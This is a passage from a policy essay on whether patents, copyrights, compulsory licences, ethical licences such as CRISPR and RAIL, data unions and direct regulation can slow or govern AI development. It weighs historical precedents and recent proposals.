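The oldest American example of a compulsory licence came from player pianos. Around 1900, their makers sold paper rolls that reproduced songs, and composers wanted to be paid. One manufacturer, Aeolian, had signed exclusive contracts with many music publishers, and Congress feared it would control the market. In 1909 Congress therefore let anyone record a song for 2 cents a copy once its owner had allowed somebody else to record it. The licence kept the business open to small manufacturers, and critics of exclusive data deals want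 the same kind of openness today.

But the price stayed at 2 cents until 1978, while prices in general rose about sixfold. Peukert considers setting a rate too low worse than setting it slightly too high, because underpaid creators produce less, and an authority would have to revise its rate much more often than Congress did. Under a statutory licence, somebody also has to find the people to pay. When the United States set up a new body to collect songwriters' streaming royalties, the streaming services handed over $424 million that they could not match to an owner.

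India has gone furthest towards such a licence for AI. In a December 2025 working paper, a government committee proposed letting developers train on any work they had lawfully obtained, with no right for owners to refuse. Developers would pay a share of their revenue, at a rate set by a government-appointed body, but only once their product earned money. A single organisation would collect the payments and pass them to creators. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented and asked for a copyright exception instead.

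European politicians have been more cautious. In March 2026 the European Parliament called for fair payment and sector-by-sector licensing but rejected a single flat-rate licence for all training. That month the British government dropped its earlier preference for a copyright exception that owners could opt out of. Spain withdrew a draft decree in early 2025 after artists protested. The decree would have let collecting societies license works for AI on behalf of non-members. No large country appears to have a statutory licence for commercial AI training in force.

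Some artists do not want a machine to learn from their work at any price, a difficulty that the Spanish protests point to and Peukert's totals leave out. A statutory licence gives these artists a small payment but no right to refuse.

### Letting software negotiate

AI may itself make small licences affordable. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people can reach an efficient result by bargaining when bargaining costs nothing. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Séb Krier suggested that AI agents could bring that cost closer to zero for many disputes by negotiating for people who would never find the time.

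Training data looks like a good candidate for negotiation by agents. Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens are equivalent to 15 billion short articles. If a person negotiated each licence at a cost of $50, the total would be $750 billion. If two agents could negotiate each one for a cent, the total would be $150 million, a tenth of the $1.5 billion that the developer in the earlier example was willing to pay. Collecting societies charge about the same share, but with agents each owner could still set a price, refuse, or attach conditions on how developers use the model, including safety conditions.

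Simple systems for collecting payment for the use of online content already exist. YouTube's Content ID detects copyrighted material in uploaded videos and lets the owner block the video or take its advertising revenue. Owners choose the revenue in more than 90 per cent of cases, according to Peukert. In July 2025 the internet company Cloudflare began testing a system that lets a website set a price that crawlers must pay to access each page.

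Neither system involves much negotiation, and more capable agents would not remove every obstacle. An agent cannot buy a licence from an owner nobody can identify. A crawler that is asked to pay for an article on one website may find a free copy on another. Agents may also bargain badly. When Microsoft researchers built a simulated market for them in 2025, many agents took the first offer they received.

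Cheap negotiation does not prevent royalty stacking either. If a developer needs both a text society's catalogue and a music society's, and each society's agent sets the royalty that earns its own society the most, the agents will in a fraction of a second reach the prices Cournot described, which add up to more than a single owner of both catalogues would charge.

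## Using fragmented rights to govern AI

Most people who study high combined royalties and failed negotiations want to get rid of them, but someone who thinks AI is spreading faster than anyone can make it safe might prefer to keep them.

There are two ways to govern AI with patents and copyrights: a general brake and a use ban. A general brake would leave these rights scattered among many owners, without pools or statutory licences, so that AI as a whole spreads more slowly. It works only if many owners fail to agree. Under a use ban, the owner of one important right licenses it widely but forbids particular uses, such as weapons. This can work with a single owner who is willing to enforce the ban.

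Hardly anyone has argued openly for using fragmented rights to slow AI in general. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt work on the most powerful models, has proposed a ban on training with copyrighted works, partly because a ban would slow progress. Most rights holders want payment rather than delay. The most prominent claims that copyright could stop AI have come from those who want developers freed from it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that copyright liability would "kill or significantly hamper" the development of AI models. OpenAI told the White House in 2025 that America would effectively lose the AI race if Chinese developers could use data that American ones could not. Both had money at stake, and their warnings have not had a proper test, because Judge Alsup held that training was fair use and Anthropic paid its $1.5 billion only for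 piracy.

### What a general brake would need

A general brake makes AI safer only if five things are true:

1. The rights cover the systems that are dangerous.
2. Owners can enforce them before anyone deploys those systems.
3. Owners refuse permission instead of selling it.
4. Developers cannot escape by using substitutes or working abroad.
5. The delay does not fall mainly on small firms and safety researchers.

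Patents and copyrights cover what people have invented or written, which has little to do with danger. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). No body of patents or copyrights matches any of these risks. A patent on attention covers a model that helps pupils with their homework as much as one that helps somebody design a virus. Copyright protects the wording of a virology paper but not the facts in it. Using these rights to slow AI would mostly slow ordinary products, because royalties are heaviest around phones, video and wireless connections. This weakens the argument a supporter could make that the danger comes from general capability, so anything that slows AI as a whole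 will help.

Enforcement also tends to come late, because owners of patents and copyrights mostly sue once there is money to claim. Fear of a lawsuit can deter companies sooner, as it seems to have done when film studios held back 4K releases and HP switched off video decoders. But an AI developer can't do without a model the way those companies could do without a feature. A developer can also use a dangerous model inside its own company, where no rights owner can inspect it.

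Phone patents and Anthropic's settlement with authors suggest that most rights owners would rather be paid than block a product. Thomson Reuters refused to license its content to Ross, but it sells its own AI research tools to lawyers, so the refusal determined who would supply the AI, not whether lawyers got it. The best argument that fragmented rights can slow AI is that a long list of owners probably includes someone who will refuse at any price. This matters only if the developer needs every right on the list. If a novelist refuses, the developer can leave their books out of the training data.

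Developers can also get around a refusal to license. Streaming services could use AV1 instead of HEVC, and developers have trained a useful, if dated, language model on the Common Pile. Training a model abroad is even easier. Getty Images dropped its British claim over how Stability AI trained its image generator because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. Robots are easier to stop because customs officers can hold them at the border. Under the EU's AI Act, developers who sell general-purpose models in the EU are also expected to respect its copyright rules wherever they train. Both measures keep a product out of one market without preventing its development. If American rights holders slowed American developers and nobody slowed Chinese ones, the only effect might be to change who builds the most powerful systems.

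The delay would hurt small firms most, because they are less able than Anthropic to survive a lawsuit. Websites that block every crawler also shut out researchers, including those who study whether models are safe. Someone who wants to slow the spread of AI might welcome fewer developers, because a government can inspect five companies more easily than five hundred. This is a serious argument if the main worry is misuse by many people, but a poor one if the worry is that a few companies will gain too much power, which Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, consider a central danger of AI.

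A new law could ease some of these problems, for instance by requiring developers to disclose their training data so that owners could sue earlier. It is much harder to see how any law could make owners want to withhold their rights rather than sell them, or give them power over developers in other countries.

### The Broad Institute's CRISPR licences

The best-documented use ban comes from gene editing. CRISPR-Cas9 is a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. The Broad Institute, a research centre linked to MIT and Harvard, holds important patents on using it in plant, animal and human cells. A rival group around the University of California holds overlapping patents.

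When the Broad licensed its patents to Editas Medicine in 2014, Editas agreed not to modify human embryos or germ cells (sperm and eggs), and not to edit animals to grow organs for transplant. In September 2016 the Broad licensed the agricultural company Monsanto and added three more bans. Rozen, in *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*, gave the institute's reasons:

- Gene drives make an altered gene pass to more than the usual half of an organism's offspring, so that it spreads through a wild population. They might stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria, but they could also disrupt ecosystems.
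- Sterile "terminator" seeds would force farmers to buy new seed every year.
- Edited tobacco might lead people to smoke more. The Broad still allowed research that used tobacco as a model plant, and the use of tobacco plants to manufacture other products.

Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues (2017), in *The rise of the ethical license*, welcomed this approach because a patent owner can act without waiting for a consensus and can write a narrow ban that a court will enforce. They admitted that each ban makes a licence less valuable, and that many owners will not want to give up income or take responsibility for moral judgements.

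#### Bans and rival patents

A rival set of patents can strengthen a ban or defeat it, depending on whether users need both sets. Suppose two owners each have an independent 30 per cent chance of insisting on a ban. A seed company that needs licences from both has a 51 per cent chance of facing a ban. If either licence will do, the chance falls to 9 per cent, because both owners would have to insist. An anticommons, in which users need every owner's permission, therefore suits use bans rather well, since users must meet the strictest owner's terms.

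Companies that wanted to use CRISPR in farming needed both the Broad Institute's patents and the University of California group's. DuPont Pioneer controlled the California patents for agricultural use, and in 2017 it agreed with the Broad to license the two sets together. The Broad's *Removing a major CRISPR licensing roadblock in agriculture* notes that the joint licence kept the bans on gene drives, sterile seeds and tobacco products for human use. The agreement removed an obstacle to ordinary crops and extended the bans to patents the Broad did not own.

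The two camps reached similar terms elsewhere. Britain's Medical Research Council sells edited mice under licences from both, and Caribou Biosciences' *Caribou Limited Use Label License*, which covers the University of California's patents, appears alongside the Broad's. Both licences exclude gene drives and human germline editing. They also exclude ordinary commercial uses, so they are weaker evidence of what either camp would do if offered a large payment.

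The bans were weaker where users had alternatives. The European Patent Office revoked the Broad's main European patent in 2018. IPI's *CRISPR technology* (2024), a report from the Swiss intellectual property office, suggests that a plant breeder could avoid an exclusive licence by using CRISPR to find the right edit and then making the final plant with TALEN, an older and more laborious tool. The same method could also help a breeder avoid a ban. By 2020 more than 1,850 companies and institutes had applied for CRISPR patents, according to data in *The Role of Patents and Licensing* (Matthews, Brown and colleagues, 2021). Even the ownership of the original tool is not fully settled. An American patent board ruled for the Broad again in March 2026, but disputes with two other claimants could take several more years, according to WSGR's *PTAB Again Rules in Favor of Broad in CRISPR-Cas9 Patent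 Dispute* (2026).

#### Did the bans work?

There is little evidence that the bans prevented anything. Nobody appears to have sold terminator seeds made with CRISPR, but nobody had sold terminator seeds before either, and a United Nations body had recommended a moratorium on them in 2000. Much of the work on gene drives takes place in universities, where the commercial licences hardly apply. According to the Broad Institute's *Licensing gene editing systems*, academic and non-profit researchers need no written licence. In 2018 scientists at Imperial College London used a CRISPR gene drive to wipe out caged populations of malaria mosquitoes.

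The clearest failure came that November, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. The Broad's refusal to license such work did not stop him. A patent owner could at most have sued him afterwards for money, whereas a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

The Broad has signed more than 200 non-exclusive gene-editing licences since 2014. The bans probably influenced companies with investors and reputations to protect, but those companies were the least likely to edit a baby's genes.

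The Broad was not elected to make these decisions. Matthews and colleagues report that in 2021 a World Health Organization committee called restrictions in patent licences efficient compared with legislation but "certainly not democratic". Scheinerman and Sherkow (2021) warn in *Governance Choices of Genome Editing Patents* that private bans could also be reversed quickly. Jacob Sherkow, a law professor, had co-written Guerrini's more hopeful article four years earlier.

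AI has no close equivalent of the CRISPR patents. Google's patent on the transformer may come nearest. If Google tried to attach conditions to its use, large rivals could assert their own patents against Google, and developers in countries where Google has no patent could ignore the conditions.

### Responsible AI Licences

AI developers have tried their own bans on certain uses, mostly attached to model weights. A Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) lets anyone use a model for any purpose except those on a list. The language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion made these licences well known in 2022. Stable Diffusion's list includes exploiting children, spreading false information to harm others, giving medical advice and predicting whether someone will commit a crime.

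Anyone who passes on Stable Diffusion, or a modified version, must put the licence's bans into an enforceable agreement with the next user. A new model also counts as a modified version if its developer trained it on the original's outputs to make it behave similarly. Developers can otherwise choose their own terms and charge what they like. This works like copyleft, except that users who share the model must pass on the bans instead of the source code.

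Such licences are widely used. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, McDuff and colleagues (2024) counted about 40,000 software and model repositories with them by the end of 2023, including GRID, a robotics platform. But users who dislike the bans can easily choose a model without them. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, put similar restrictions on its early models, then released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which has none.

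No developer appears to have taken anyone to court for breaking a RAIL. Breaches are hard to detect, because a person can run Stable Diffusion on a home computer. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that removes images of child abuse from the web, reported in 2023 that offenders were using the program to make such images. They were already risking prison, so the licence is unlikely to have deterred them. It is also unclear whether copyright protects weights that a computer produced automatically. If it does not, the developer has to rely on contract, and a user who got the model from somebody who removed the terms may never have agreed to one. This would be common, because restrictive terms are usually lost between a dataset and an application.

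A use ban can be weak against a foreign government. Meta's use policy for Llama forbade military applications, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta called the use unauthorised but had no practical way to take the model back. Owners can also change their policies quickly. Within days, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

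RAILs work better on organisations that have lawyers. A hospital group or car manufacturer, for example, will probably obey a ban in the licence without being sued. RAILs add little to existing law on crimes and weapons.

### Trusts, safety pools and data unions

#### Patents held in trust

A trust could hold patents on dangerous techniques and license them only for safe uses. The biologist Stuart Newman tried something similar in 1997, when he applied for an American patent on embryos that mix human and animal cells. He didn't intend to make them, but wanted to stop anyone else from doing so for twenty years. The patent office finally rejected his application in 2005. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, a pioneer of gene drives, has proposed using patents against researchers who work on gene drives without first disclosing their plans and the safety issues.

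For AI, such a trust would have to publish instructions for the technology it feared, because a patent must explain an invention well enough for other specialists to make it. A court might also refuse the trust an injunction under *eBay v. MercExchange* because it would sell no products, though the trust could argue that stopping a dangerous system serves the public interest. Before seeking an injunction, the trust would have to discover that a developer was using the technique on its own servers.

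#### Pools with safety duties

A patent pool could admit only developers who accept safety duties, such as outside testing. The joint CRISPR licence is a precedent. The World Health Organization's committee also recommended talking with patent owners and pool managers about ethical terms.

Developers would leave SAIL if their safety duties cost more than the licence is worth. Suppose membership lowers a developer's yearly chance of a $3 million patent dispute by 5 percentage points. Membership is then worth $150,000 a year, which leaves $125,000 for safety duties after the $25,000 fee. That amount would not pay for one experienced safety researcher at a large AI company.

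Antitrust authorities want pool members to stay free to license separately, so a developer that rejected the safety duties could ask each owner for a licence that leaves them out. The duties would hold only if every owner of an essential patent also insisted on them in its separate deals.

#### Bargaining by data producers

Vincent and colleagues want journalists, researchers, artists and other producers of information to negotiate with AI developers through organisations they trust. Because information is cheap to copy, competition pushes its price towards zero, and most of the profit goes to whoever has the scale to exploit it. A group that bargained together could ask for payment, regular reports and limits on how developers use the resulting models. Vincent and co-author Li also helped develop the idea behind RAILs.

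They urge AI safety advocates to support this, and they expect it to improve AI by keeping up the supply of good information. They do not present it as a brake. The Data Leverage Newsletter's *Almost Everybody -- Including Both Data Creators and AI Companies -- Stands to Benefit* makes a similar case with an invented example. An American developer pays $3 billion for data under new rules, but the same rules stop a rival from copying its model and save it $5 billion in contracts, leaving it $2 billion better off.

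Hollywood's writers have shown that collective bargaining can limit the use of AI. After a 148-day strike in 2023, they won a contract that bars studios from making writers use AI and from treating AI text as a writer's work. The contract left open whether studios may train AI on scripts. The writers had a union, and American law lets unions bargain over pay. But novelists and freelance photographers who set a joint price could break antitrust law, so Vincent and colleagues ask competition authorities for an explicit exemption.

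A group also needs something it can withhold. If training on lawfully bought books is fair use, a group of novelists has little leverage over AI developers. Workers who produce training data for robots may have more. If they record thousands of hours of a robot hand folding clothes, they could refuse to record more until a developer accepted their terms, even if copyright gave them no rights in the recordings.

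### When governments override the owners

Patents can slow the spread of AI and robotics only as long as the government allows it. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, the US federal government and contractors working for it with its consent can use any patented invention without the owner's permission. The owner cannot get an injunction against this use and can only sue the government for "reasonable and entire compensation". A similar rule covers copyright.

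Scheinerman and Sherkow recount that the military's medical supply agency used the law in the late 1950s to buy the antibiotic tetracycline more cheaply. More recently, the threat of using it has been enough. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the prospect of government use encouraged the maker of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin to lower its price. Congress made a similar threat against aircraft patents in 1917.

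The government has further rights over inventions it helped to fund. It can use them for free, and it can "march in" and make the owner license an invention to others if the owner has not brought it into practical use or if public health requires it. No agency had formally marched in by the time Scheinerman and Sherkow wrote. These rights could apply to MIT's or the University of Tennessee's AI patents if federal grants paid for any of the research behind them.

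Compulsory licences go further, because they let a private company use a patent against the owner's wishes. They are almost unknown in American patent law, but the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property allows them under certain conditions. Brazil, Ecuador, India, South Africa and Thailand have used them, mainly to get cheaper medicines. Swiss law allows compulsory licences for research tools, a provision the Swiss report describes as relevant to CRISPR.

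All these powers increase the use of an invention, and none lets a government forbid something the patent owner allows. They would also exempt the wrong uses from a general brake. If owners refused to license the parts of a capable robot, the Pentagon could still have a contractor build one for the army, while a hospital that wanted the same robot to move patients would have to wait. The American government could override a use ban in the same way, including the Broad's ban on gene drives.

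### Direct regulation

A law can target a danger directly, regardless of who owns the technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined legislation for companies that build the most advanced models. They would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic's earlier proposal in June included fines tied to global revenue that would rise with repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026).

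This is far better targeted than a general brake. It would exempt a warehouse robot that runs a small model but cover a powerful model that never leaves its developer's servers. Anthropic has an interest in rules that it can afford and smaller rivals may not, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". But Amodei's outline covers only frontier developers, while royalties and lawsuits can reach any firm. Anthropic is also a founder of SAIL, so it has been helping to remove patent obstacles while its chief executive asks for slower frontier development. The two positions are consistent if one thinks that patents slow technologies that should not be slowed.

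The best reason to consider using patents and copyright to govern AI is speed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Patents and copyrights already exist, so an owner can write a ban into its next licence without waiting for new legislation. But enforcing that ban in court can take years. Thomson Reuters won on appeal more than six years after filing its suit, and several generations of models were released and replaced in that time.

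A general brake made of scattered rights is hard to remove when circumstances change, because the rights are hard to gather again and copyrights last for decades. It might still slow the spread of AI long after researchers had made AI safe. Use bans have the opposite problem, since an owner can drop one in an afternoon. Congress can amend a law, though slowly, and Amodei's waiting period would end automatically.

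Legislators also have to defend their decisions to voters, while patent owners answer mainly to shareholders or trustees. But governments can be unaccountable too. The legal research organisation LawAI criticises government action against AI companies that lacks due process and relies on powers nobody designed for frontier AI. It wants legislation instead, and discusses a federal safety bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan negotiated in 2026. Using patent law to slow AI would invite the same complaint, because nobody designed patents to do that either.

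The political scientist Shobita Parthasarathy has proposed a compromise for gene editing, in which a government committee would decide which patents need public control. The model is Congress's decision in the 1940s to exclude atomic weapons from patenting. Feeney, Cockbain and Sterckx (2021), in *Ethics, Patents and Genome Editing*, object that such a committee could lose the speed of private licensing without gaining full democratic legitimacy. They prefer enforceable international rules and see patents as a stop-gap until those exist.

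That seems the right role for use bans in AI as well. The Broad banned gene drives in 2016, while a committee of the National Academy of Sciences was still gathering information to guide American policy on gene editing. A company with the best recordings of robot hands could ban their use in weapons just as quickly, as long as it kept the recordings on its own servers and gave access only to customers who had signed an agreement not to use them that way.
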